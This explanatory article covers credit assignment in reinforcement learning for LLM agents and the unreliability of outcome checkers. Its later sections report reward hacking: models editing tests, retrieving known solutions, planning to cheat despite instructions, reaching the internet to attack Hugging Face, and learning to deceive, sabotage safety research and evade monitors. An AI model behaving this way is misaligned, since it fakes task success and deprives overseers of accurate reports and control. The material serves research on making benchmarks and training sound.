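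Training on results may even teach a model to judge steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if a model can accurately predict whether a solution is correct, its written thoughts must contain information about which steps are right. The proof assumes that success depends closely on the steps and that there is no easy shortcut to the prediction. This could explain why Uesato and colleagues' outcome reward model agreed so well with human step labels in arithmetic. Agent tasks fit these assumptions less well, because an agent can make a mistake, repair it and still succeed.

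### Where progress has sped up

If outcome rewards work best where a program can check the answer, progress should be fastest there. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a similar pattern in April. Progress had sped up on three of its four measures: a general index of capabilities, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The data best fit a jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by progress among reasoning models two to three times as fast as among other models.

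The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data on this measure, so it could have missed a change.

This is suggestive evidence for outcome rewards, but it doesn't isolate their effect, because developers also gave models more computing power per question and had them write out long chains of reasoning around the same time. Epoch AI also warns that the acceleration may not extend to tasks that are hard to verify, because the three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics. But scores on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the work, have since risen quickly too, so progress is clearly not confined to tasks with automatic checks.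 It is unclear how much of this rise came from training on final results.

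## Ways to divide credit among the steps

Plain GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same credit, and attempts at long tasks take a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each one. Some methods keep the single final reward and only divide it differently among the steps. Others add new information by rewarding milestones or having a judge model score every step.

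PPO, the older method, already divides credit through a second model, which predicts the final reward from each point in an attempt. A step that raises the prediction gets credit. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, describes this credit as finer-grained than GRPO's but approximate. It has helped little in practice. On ALFWorld's household tasks, PPO reached 80.4% and GRPO 77.6% with a 7-billion-weight model, but with a 1.5-billion-weight model PPO reached 54.4% and GRPO 72.8%. Predicting success halfway through a task is presumably too hard for the smaller model.

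### Comparing attempts that reach the same state

Those figures come from *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), which introduced a method called GiGPO. It finds points where several attempts were in exactly the same state and compares what the agent did next. For the eight attempts at the travel claim in the previous section, two of which succeeded, it would work like this:

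1. The trainer runs all eight attempts from identical copies of the mailbox and the claims system, and the checker grades each final state.
2. Each attempt gets an advantage from its final reward, as in GRPO: +1.73 for a success and −0.58 for a failure.
3. A program groups all steps that started from the same state. Suppose four attempts reach a state in which claim 119 is complete but not yet submitted, and the empty claim 118 is still in the system. Attempts 1 and 2 list the open claims, delete 118 and succeed. Attempts 3 and 4 submit at once and fail.
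4. Each action in this group gets the final reward that followed it, minus the group's mean and divided by its standard deviation. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the step advantages are +1 and −1.
5. The trainer adds the two advantages and updates the model as in GRPO.

| Attempts | Action in the shared state | Episode advantage | Step advantage | Sum |
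|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | List the open claims | +1.73 | +1.00 | +2.73 |
| 3 and 4 | Submit claim 119 | −0.58 | −1.00 | −1.58 |

A single step advantage can still be misleading. Just before this point, all four attempts attached the right receipts from the same state. The two that later failed get −1 for this correct action, but the other two get +1, so the four step advantages cancel out. Where the attempts took different actions, the step advantages don't cancel, and they are higher for listing the claims than for submitting.

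The step comparison adds most when only some attempts reach a state. If all eight attempts had passed through that state exactly once, the step advantages would have equaled the episode advantages, ignoring discounting.

GiGPO can also discount rewards, so that a detour earns less than a direct route. In the paper's example from WebShop, the simulated store, an agent opens the wrong product, returns to the search results, opens the right product and buys it. In another attempt, the agent clicks "next page" from the same results and never finds the product. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a purchase one step after the right click, the right click has a return of 0.95, the wrong click 0.86 and "next page" 0. This ranks the three actions correctly, but the average is 0.60, so the wrong click still counts as better than average.

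The grouping needs no extra attempts and adds about half a second to a training iteration of 363 seconds. It does need states that repeat, and if none do, GiGPO becomes ordinary GRPO. In ALFWorld, at least 65% of the groups contained more than one step, partly because agents early in training kept looping. States repeat less often in real software. Two attempts at the Astropy bug would rarely produce exactly the same code, and a claims system stamps every record with the time, although a harness could ignore timestamps, as *Agent-Diff* does when it compares databases.

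The paper suggests matching similar states, which is risky when a small difference decides the result. For example, a claims system with a stray empty claim looks almost identical to one without it, but that claim can change the outcome.

### Judging steps in hindsight

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, avoid the need for repeated states. Their method, HCAPO, adds the successful final state to the model's prompt and measures how probable the model now finds each action that the agent took. Let $p_t$ be this probability for step $t$, averaged over the action's tokens, and $\bar p$ its mean over the attempt. The step's value is

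$$Q_t = \rho_t\,\gamma^{T-t}R, \qquad \rho_t = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{p_t}{\bar p},\ 0.8,\ 1.2\right).$$

The trainer compares these values across the group and adds the result to GRPO's usual advantage. If the prompt shows that the travel claim ends with only claim 119 in the system, the model should assign a very high probability to deleting claim 118, and that step should get more credit than an unnecessary search. The limits of 0.8 and 1.2 keep the model's estimate from changing any step's value by more than a fifth.

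The formula does not show where a failed attempt went wrong. If $R$ is 0, every step has a value of 0, regardless of how the model rates it.

The model also tended to undervalue preparation. In household tasks it rated the step that cleaned an object as useful, but sometimes gave low scores to walking to the right place or opening a cupboard, which the agent had to do before it could clean anything. Averaging each step's value with that of the next step, as Tan and colleagues tried, raised ALFWorld success from 91.4% to 96.9% with the larger model, but only from 87.0% to 87.2% with the smaller one.

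The table gives success rates without this averaging and uses the better of GiGPO's two variants for each kind of task. The last two columns come from Liu and colleagues, who reran both older methods while testing *RSPO*.

| Task and model size | GRPO | GiGPO | HCAPO | GRPO, second study | GiGPO, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | 72.8% | 86.7% | 87.0% | 69.0% | 88.8% |
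| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 77.6% | 90.8% | 91.4% | 78.4% | 92.4% |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion | 56.8% | 67.4% | 68.5% | 65.1% | 67.4% |
| WebShop, 7 billion | 66.1% | 75.2% | 73.8% | 68.5% | 75.3% |

Dividing the credit clearly helps on ALFWorld, where GiGPO's lead of about 14 points held up in the second study. The evidence from WebShop is weaker. With the smaller model, GiGPO's lead shrank from 10.6 points to 2.3, almost entirely because plain GRPO did better in the second study.

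HCAPO and GiGPO look about equally good. Tan and colleagues copied their GRPO and GiGPO figures from the GiGPO paper instead of rerunning the methods, and the differences between HCAPO and GiGPO are smaller than the usual variation between runs. For WebShop with the larger model, they compared HCAPO with the GiGPO variant that scored 72.8%, although the other variant scored 75.2%, which is higher than HCAPO's score.

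HCAPO did make the agent more direct. Its WebShop attempts averaged about 5.8 steps by the end of training, compared with 7.8 under GRPO.

These are short tasks, since ALFWorld episodes stop after 50 steps and WebShop episodes after 15.

### Rewards for milestones

A trainer can add information by rewarding progress before the task ends. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) does this for web tasks with a method called MiRA. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, splits each task into milestones. If the task is to review the to-do list on GitLab and open the first item, the milestones are logging in, reaching the list, reviewing it and opening the item.

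Gemini then marks where recorded attempts reached each milestone, and a program estimates progress for the steps in between. If an attempt reaches the first of three milestones at step 2 and the second at step 4, the task counts as half done at step 3. A second model learns to predict this progress from the current page and the actions so far. During training, the agent gets an extra reward proportional to each change in predicted progress. The formula resembles the potential-based rewards described earlier, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their version doesn't strictly satisfy the theorem that makes those rewards safe.

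MiRA raised the success rate of Gemma3-12B on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite from 6.4% to 43.0%. Most of that gain had nothing to do with milestones:

| Training of Gemma3-12B | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4% |
| Imitation only | 30.9% |
| Imitation, then DigiRL | 33.3% |
| Imitation, then WebRL | 35.1% |
| MiRA without milestone rewards | About 35% |
| MiRA | 43.0% |

DigiRL and WebRL are earlier methods that train on final success. Imitation accounts for 24.5 points of MiRA's 36.6-point gain, reinforcement learning without milestones for about 4, and the milestone rewards for about 8, or roughly 13 tasks. This split is approximate because MiRA's parts depend on one another. When Wang and colleagues kept the milestones but changed the rule for updating the model, success fell to about 33%, lower than without milestones.

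An improvement of 8 points is still worthwhile, and it came from a teacher, Gemini 2.5 Pro, that completed only 23.0% of the tasks itself. Naming sensible milestones is evidently easier than completing the tasks, which is encouraging for tasks that no current model can finish.

The milestones helped track progress but were a poor definition of success. Of the attempts that reached every milestone, 21% still failed, while 40% of the successful attempts skipped at least one milestone. A list of milestones therefore has some of the same problems as a recorded path.

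Milestones for the travel claim might be finding the receipts, reading the policy, creating a claim and submitting it. The agent could reach all four and leave the duplicate behind. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the agent's failures. After MiRA training, it got stuck in about 21% of attempts, down from 33% after imitation alone, but stopped with a wrong result more often, in about 31%. Other trained agents did this too. The judge that decided final success during training often checked whether the agent had reached the right page but not the details of its answer, so better milestones alone wouldn't have fixed the problem.

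Milestone rewards also can't help an agent that never reaches the first milestone, because its milestone rewards and its final reward are all zero.

A grading rubric can also supply milestones if the trainer runs its checks during the episode. This would be easy for the five conditions of the travel claim, because a program can test them instantly. It would be much harder for KLong's paper reproductions, where the judge model was already a bottleneck when it graded each attempt only once.

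### Training a judge of steps

Many useful steps don't complete a milestone, so some researchers train a model to judge every step. Judges developed for mathematics do badly when the steps are actions. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested several of these judges on agents that analyze data by writing and running code, and found two common mistakes in their judgments.

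The judges missed errors that produced no error message. One agent reported that it had drawn a 5.5 km risk zone on a map of deforestation. The code ran and saved an image without the zone, and the judge accepted the step. The judges also gave low scores to reasonable exploration. An agent that guesses a column's name, gets an error and then looks up the right name has lost almost nothing, yet the judges often scored the first guess very low. They would probably give the retry in the travel claim a low score as well.

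Qiu and colleagues built a judge called DataPRM that can run its own code to inspect the data. It gives each step a score of 1 if the step is correct, 0.5 if it contains an error the agent can learn from and correct, and 0 if it contains a mistake the agent can't recover from. A larger model labeled most of the training data, and its labels matched human ones in 86 of 100 spot checks.

In the first test, DataPRM, a judge with 4 billion parameters, picked the best of 16 attempts at each question in a data-analysis benchmark. Its picks were correct 40.9% of the time, compared with 38.0% for a simple majority vote and 29.1% for a mathematics judge with 72 billion parameters.

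They then trained an agent with 7 billion weights, using the final result for half of the reward and the average step score for the other half. It reached 78.73% on DABench and 64.84% on TableBench, two sets of questions about data, and did better on both than an agent trained on final results alone.

Training on final results alone also made the agent explore less. Its entropy, which measures how varied a model's choices are, fell to about 0.12 after 200 updates, and its reward stopped rising. When training included step scores, entropy stayed around 0.18 and the reward kept rising. The chance of at least one success in three tries rose only with step scores.

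This is good evidence that step scores can improve training, but it doesn't show that crediting individual steps helps. Qiu and colleagues averaged the step scores into one number per attempt, and GRPO then gave every step in the attempt the same advantage, so the benefit must come from grading whole attempts more finely. Their groups contained only four attempts, which made groups with no signal more common for the outcome-only agent. Larger groups might have prevented some of the collapse.

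An agent can also raise its average score by adding trivial but correct steps. One bad step out of four gives an average of 0.75, and four more correct steps would raise it to 0.875. Qiu and colleagues don't report this happening, and half of the reward still depended on the result.

The danger is greater when the agent trains on step scores alone. Liu and colleagues tried this in WebShop, using a judge trained to divide final rewards among the steps. The agent's success rate rose at first and then fell, while its average step score kept rising, because it had learned to take steps that the judge scored highly even when they didn't lead to the right product.

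Step rewards did much better than outcome rewards in a recent comparison on grade-school mathematics. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a very small model (half a billion weights) on the GSM8K problems used in the early studies of step labels. The step reward was the share of the model's calculations that matched a reference solution, with a penalty for writing far too many steps. The outcome reward was based only on the answer.

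| Reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.73% |
| 90% steps, 10% outcome | 61.10% |
| 50% steps, 50% outcome | 57.40% |
| Outcome only | 53.75% |
| 10% steps, 90% outcome | 49.30% |

A ten-point lead is large, but each figure comes from a single training run. The last row is a reason for caution, because the model did worse with the outcome reward plus a few step rewards than with either kind of reward alone. This could be a real conflict between the two signals or an unlucky run.

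The step-trained model's reasoning wasn't better, although the paper's abstract says it was. In a sample of 45 problems, only 22% of its solutions were logically valid, compared with 40% for the outcome-trained model and 60% for the model with 90% step rewards. The step-trained model wrote too many steps and sometimes contradicted itself, perhaps because the reward checked each calculation separately but not whether the calculations fitted together.

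The result is also hard to apply to agents. A school problem has a short solution with fairly predictable intermediate numbers. The last of these is normally the answer, so the step reward already includes much of the outcome. For a task with many good routes, rewarding steps that match a reference would have the same flaws as path matching.

### What a fair comparison would cost

A method that scores steps usually uses more compute per attempt than plain GRPO, so comparing the two after the same number of updates can be unfair. A fair comparison would give both methods the same total compute, which would allow more attempts with GRPO.

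Suppose a step judge adds 60% to the compute needed for each attempt. The compute for a GRPO group of eight judged attempts would then be enough for about 13 unjudged ones. At a success rate of 2%, this larger group size would raise the share of groups with both successes and failures from 15% to 23%. The judge is worth using only if it improves training more than the extra attempts would.

*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its method with a control called Budget-Matched GRPO. The method restores the environment to points partway through an attempt and lets the agent continue from there. The control uses additional complete attempts instead.

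*Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) gives some indication of how much extra attempts help, although it tests reasoning problems rather than agent tasks. On problems like those in training, raising the number of attempts per update from 16 to 64 improved GRPO's final score from 53.8 to 56.2, while the paper's own credit method, CompPO, reached 61.4 with 16. On a separate group of benchmarks, the extra attempts raised GRPO from 57.5 to 60.2, close to CompPO's 61.7. These are single runs, so the 1.5-point gap in particular may be due to chance.

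GiGPO adds almost no computation, and HCAPO's hindsight scoring takes only 8.3% of training time. GRPO could use that time for about 9% more attempts, which is very unlikely to close a gap of 14 points. For these methods, the quality of the baseline matters more than the extra computation. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares selected versions of its own trained models with GRPO figures quoted from the GiGPO experiments. One of those models was trained for 300 updates, twice as many as Tan and colleagues used, although the paper also reports its result at update 150. Comparing the best version of a new method with a single published number for the old one favors the new method even if neither is better.

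MiRA and DataPRM need substantial extra resources, which are harder to count. MiRA needs Gemini 2.5 Pro to write and check milestones. DataPRM uses about 21,000 tokens per sample it verifies, and also requires labeling more than 7,000 training examples. Both methods also use knowledge from larger models that the outcome-only agent never received. A fairer baseline for MiRA would use the same number of Gemini calls to check the final answer more strictly, which might also make the agent stop with a wrong result less often.

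A convincing test would fix one budget for attempts, judges and labels, tune both methods equally, repeat each run several times, and measure final success on new tasks. None of the experiments with GiGPO, HCAPO, MiRA or DataPRM did all of this, and none used tasks as long as those in *OSWorld 2.0*. It isn't clear which method would do better on tasks that long. A single reward gives less information about each step as tasks get longer, so there is more to gain from dividing it well. But attempts are less likely to pass through the same state, and a judge has to interpret a much longer history to score a step.

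## Errors in the final check and agents that exploit them

Every method in the previous section still needs a final check to decide which attempts succeeded, and the argument for outcome rewards depends on that check being reliable. But a checker can give a false pass, such as accepting a travel claim with a stray duplicate, or a false fail, such as rejecting a correct claim because the agent wrote "£320.00" where the checker expected "320". Agents can learn to produce false passes, and recent ones often try to.

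### How a small error rate spoils a third of the passes

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts at long tasks and 100 of them are good. The checker passes 5% of bad attempts and fails 10% of good ones, so it passes 90 of the 100 good attempts and 45 of the 900 bad ones. The reported success rate is 13.5%, and a third of the passes are bad attempts. A 5% error rate produces this many wrong passes because there are nine times as many bad attempts as good ones.

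Write $p$ for the true success rate, $f_+$ for the false-pass rate and $f_-$ for the false-fail rate. The reported rate is

$$f_+ + (1 - f_+ - f_-)\,p = 0.05 + 0.85\,p.$$

With the same checker, the errors look very different for weak and strong agents:

| Truly good attempts | Reported success | Share of passes that are wrong | Share of fails that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.7% | 73% | 0.2% |
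| 10% | 13.5% | 33% | 1% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% | 10% |
| 90% | 81.5% | 0.6% | 49% |

False passes do the most harm on tasks that agents rarely complete, including many long ones. False fails matter most on benchmarks that agents have nearly mastered, where half of the remaining failures may be errors by the checker.

If the error rates are the same for every agent, the ranking stays the same, although the gaps between agents' scores shrink by 15%. But the rates can differ between agents, and then the ranking can be wrong. Suppose one agent succeeds on 20% of tasks and has a reported score of 22%. Another succeeds on only 10% but tends to exploit loopholes, so the checker passes 15% of its failed attempts. The second agent's reported score is 22.5%, so it ranks higher.

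### Training with a faulty checker

Training can tolerate a surprising amount of random error. GRPO compares each attempt with its group's average, so the constant 0.05 cancels out. What remains is the average difference in reward between a good attempt and a bad one, which falls from 1 to 0.85. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, write this difference as

$$J = 1 - f_+ - f_-.$$

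Learning slows as $J$ falls and stops when $J$ reaches zero. Below zero, the checker passes bad attempts more often than good ones, and the model gets worse. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, the trainers reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, and a model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a test, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. A different model collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed, so the formula is a rough guide.

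The damage is much greater when a model can learn to trigger the error. In work the survey describes, Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly passed answers containing a particular word. The model's true success rate ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when trained with an accurate checker. When the word triggered the error only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it.

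An error like this can be very hard to notice before training. Suppose the checker for the travel claim accepts invented receipts. Its false-pass rate is tiny while very few attempts include them. But training rewards those attempts, so invented receipts become more common and the false-pass rate rises. A developer who measured the checker's accuracy only before training would miss this.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics and short programs, and 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used a Qwen model. Exploitable errors could be worse on long agent tasks, since an agent with tools has many more ways to influence its own grade, but Gupta and Joshi found no study of how a checker's errors affect training on such tasks.

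### Good work that checkers rejected

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looked for false fails among 150 published attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models judged each attempt from its actions, reasoning and screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the attempts, including all those on which the models disagreed.

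They concluded that 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases the agent had done the task, but the checker rejected its work. In the other seven, the task was broken.

| Benchmark | Failures audited | Good work rejected | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena, web tasks with images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
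| AssistantBench, questions about the live web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| WorkArena, tasks in business software | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The causes differ by benchmark. WebArena's text matching rejected acceptable answers, including a correct list of five book recommendations. OSWorld's checkers missed alternative solutions, and one of its tasks involved the battery level of a virtual machine without a battery. AssistantBench sends agents to the live web, where they encountered search engines that did not work and tests to block bots.

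WorkArena's checkers look up specific records and fields, much like a checker for the travel claim would. None of their 24 sampled verdicts was wrong, which is encouraging for office tasks, but the sample is small. If one verdict in ten were wrong, a sample of 24 would still contain no errors about 8% of the time.

The overall figure is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 10.4% to 22.0%, and the raters often disagreed. On the 104 attempts that both models and both groups of people judged, the share of verdicts they considered wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%.

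The false-fail rate is the share of good attempts that the checker fails, which is different from the share of recorded failures that were good work. Suppose 10.7% of an agent's recorded failures were good work, as in the audit, and there were no false passes. If the agent scored 30%, its true success rate was about 37%, and the checker rejected a fifth of its good work. If it scored 80%, the checker rejected less than 3% of its good work.

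Dong and colleagues audited only failures, so they couldn't estimate how many passes were wrong. These benchmarks could therefore overstate agents' ability, even though their checkers reject some good work.

The kind of checker partly determines which error is more common. On one set of mathematics problems that Gupta and Joshi cite, a program that compared answers rejected 10.4% of correct solutions and accepted no wrong ones. A judge model rejected 16.2% of correct solutions and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. By the formula for $J$, the program would preserve about 90% of the training signal and the judge about 50%. Software tests also tend to err by accepting wrong solutions, because they try only some of the possible inputs.

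### The second audit of SWE-bench Verified

To choose the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidates for such faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%.

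In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem's tests import a function by a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for behavior that wasn't in the description. For example, the developers of a mathematics library had fixed three issues at once, and the benchmark describes only one of them but tests all three.

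The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only 138 of the 500 problems and chose ones that o3 often failed to solve. The audit found 82 flawed problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. The true share is probably higher, because OpenAI didn't audit the rest.

An agent that couldn't solve those 82 problems would score at most 84%. Claude Fable 5 left only 25 problems unsolved, so it must have passed at least 57 of the flawed ones. A better model might guess some unstated requirements, but memory is a likely explanation for other passes. GPT-5.2 had already solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning identified the release that had introduced it. All the models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the real fix or specific details of the description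 for some problems.

So the same faulty tests can fail a programmer who solves the stated problem and pass a model that has memorized the original solution. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

The tests also accept some incorrect patches. Gupta and Joshi report that for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it tried, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

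### Full marks for no work

In April 2026, a Berkeley team reported building an agent to exploit eight leading agent benchmarks. The agent solved no tasks, but according to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026), it scored 100% on five of the benchmarks, about 100% on a sixth, 98% on GAIA (a set of questions for general-purpose assistants) and 73% on OSWorld.

The team then built a tool to automate the search for weaknesses. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that they applied it to ten benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine. They sorted the 219 flaws it found into eight types. The table shows how many of the ten benchmarks had each type as a main flaw. Some benchmarks had two main flaws.

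| Type of weakness | Main flaw in |
|---|---|
| The agent and the checker share an environment | 4 |
| The agent can reach the answers | 2 |
| The checker runs code or data that the agent controls | 2 |
| The agent's output can manipulate a judge model | 0 |
| The text matching is too loose | 1 |
| The scoring logic has gaps | 1 |
| The checker trusts results that the agent can alter | 4 |
| The agent has more permissions than it needs | 0 |

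These results don't show that published scores are false. The tool could read each benchmark's code, which an agent often can't, although its exploits used only actions available to an agent. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a test closer to an agent's real situation. Three strong models were given 1,860 terminal tasks and told to look for shortcuts, but they couldn't see the checkers' code. The models found a way to pass 409 of the tasks (22%) without doing the work.

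Agents in ordinary evaluations get no such instruction and cheat successfully less often. In late 2025, CAISI, the group at the US standards institute NIST that evaluates AI models, searched the records of its past tests. It distinguishes solution contamination, in which an agent finds an answer it wasn't supposed to have, from grader gaming, in which an agent satisfies the check without doing the task.

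On 40 hacking challenges, GPT-5 found published solutions online three times and o3 did so once. On 498 problems from SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice looked up a later version of the code. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, passed the tests on five problems, only 1% of the total, with changes that wouldn't have worked as real fixes.

Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common. Every model guessed at the answer to at least one hacking challenge, and several models edited the tests for software problems. The edits had no effect because the grader restores the original tests before it runs them. The low rate of successful cheating is therefore due in large part to how the graders work.

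### Cheating by models since 2025

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gave early evidence that models cheat without being encouraged to. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on METR's general set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks where agents can usually see how they are scored. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run.

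METR also tried changing the instructions for one task, with 20 runs for each version:

| Addition to the instructions | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The differences could be chance because there were so few runs, but none of the instructions solved the problem. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the behavior. After o3 had produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

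*ImpossibleBench*, released by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini later that year, measures cheating more directly. It gives agents programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by violating the instructions. Researchers therefore don't have to judge whether a clever solution was legitimate.

The figures from 2026 are worse, and *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects several of them. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of a programming benchmark. In June, the coding company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI had recommended four months earlier. The reviewer judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known solution in 63% of its successful attempts. It might have solved some of those problems without doing so, but its score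 doesn't show how many.

Cheating can also make a measurement almost meaningless. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. The model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
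| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR usually counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which is sensible when evaluating a model for use. But this may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it legitimately. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

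In July 2026, OpenAI models that were supposed to be taking tests got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to find a way to cheat. Rogero reports that the models had already been exploiting an internal OpenAI system for more than two months. When OpenAI found out, it revoked their access and fixed the holes, but it kept training them, and within days they were misusing the same system again.

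It isn't clear whether cheating gets more common as models improve. According to Rogero, Cursor found that it does, except among GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* also found that it does, except among Claude models, but the benchmark *SpecBench* found that it gets less common. The choice of tasks probably explains part of the disagreement, because a strong model has less reason to cheat on a task it can easily do.

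Cheating in training may also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of a model that learned to exploit the checkers in some of its real training environments. The researchers first taught the model about possible exploits, so the study doesn't show how often a model would discover them unaided. As the model learned to cheat, it also became much more likely to deceive people, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research, none of which the checkers rewarded. Further training on human feedback removed this behavior from ordinary conversations but not from more complex tasks.

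The researchers had more success when they told the model during training that exploiting the checker was acceptable, which made the wider bad behavior much less common. Rogero notes that nobody fully understands why this works, and that later research has found gaps in it. This remedy also doesn't stop the cheating itself, so the developer still has an agent that may not do the task.

When agents are trained on outcome rewards, this makes a false pass more serious than a wasted training example. By exploiting an overlooked loophole in the travel-claim checker, an agent could learn behavior that also affects its work outside the claims system.

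### What the defenses cost

The most dependable defense is to keep the agent away from the checker, as Terminal-Bench 3.0 does by running its tests in a separate container. Wang and colleagues show why it is best to design a benchmark this way from the start. They had a coding agent repair the benchmarks they had broken, and almost all of the original exploits stopped working. But when they ran their tool again, it found new exploits, and only four repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half.

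Those four benchmarks already separated the agent from the checker better and had more predictable scoring. After three rounds of attack and repair, fewer than 10% of their tasks remained exploitable, and the tool could no longer exploit WebArena or OSWorld. Benchmarks in which the agent and the checker share an environment need a redesign, which makes new scores hard to compare with old ones.

Keeping agents away from the answers can also keep them from doing the task. CAISI gave agents internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that they could install software, and o3 used it to look up fixes. Blocking the internet would prevent this, but agents might then be unable to run the code. Other tasks, such as finding ten surgeons in New York, require agents to look things up.

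Hidden tests make it harder for an agent to write a solution that fits only the test cases. But they are also more likely to reject good work if the instructions leave something out, as in the problem with the unstated function name. Hiding the tests also doesn't fully prevent exploitation. The models that exploited 22% of terminal tasks couldn't see the checkers, and METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol using intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite.

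Adding tests helps if they are good, but good tests take effort to write. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to repair a checker were defective and rejected the known correct solution.

Reading trajectories can reveal cheating that leaves no trace in the final state. METR uses another model to flag suspicious runs, which people then review. Reviewers need a complete record. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, one of their judge models spotted 8 wrongly rejected attempts instead of 14, and the other spotted 6 instead of 10. A capable agent might also hide its cheating. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who played the part of an AI model and disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately,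 which suggests that access to a model's written reasoning is valuable.

If training penalizes every attempt that such a monitor flags, the monitor becomes part of the checker, and the agent can learn to avoid detection instead of learning not to cheat. METR cites evidence that strong training pressure has this effect. It suggests using the monitor to find loopholes and then fixing the scoring program, which takes more work but doesn't reward concealment.

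Developers can also look for loopholes before training by having strong agents attempt the tasks, as XLANG Lab did for *OSWorld 2.0*. Opus 4.8 cost $72 per task there, so one attempt at each of the 108 tasks would cost about $7,800, not including the cost of reviewing the results. Small programming tasks are much cheaper. An automated process that Gupta and Joshi describe repaired nine of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60. In another study they cite, stricter environments cut the rate of exploitation from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the number of tasks agents completed.

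People still have to decide what counts as correct, and their time is expensive. OpenAI's first audit took about 5,100 individual reviews and still missed many faults. Its second took at least 828 for 138 problems. A company that buys training tasks by the thousand is unlikely to examine each one this closely.

A trainer could instead use an expensive, trusted check only some of the time. Egashira and colleagues tried this on their arithmetic tasks. They had to use the trusted check in every second training update to prevent the worst collapse, and even then the model kept producing the word that fooled the ordinary checker. Checking that often would be impractical if the trusted check were a person reading an hour-long attempt.

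### Step judges can be fooled too

These problems weaken the case for outcome rewards, but they don't necessarily favor step rewards. A judge that scores every step might notice a fake receipt as soon as the agent creates it, but the agent then has hundreds of judgements to exploit per attempt instead of one.

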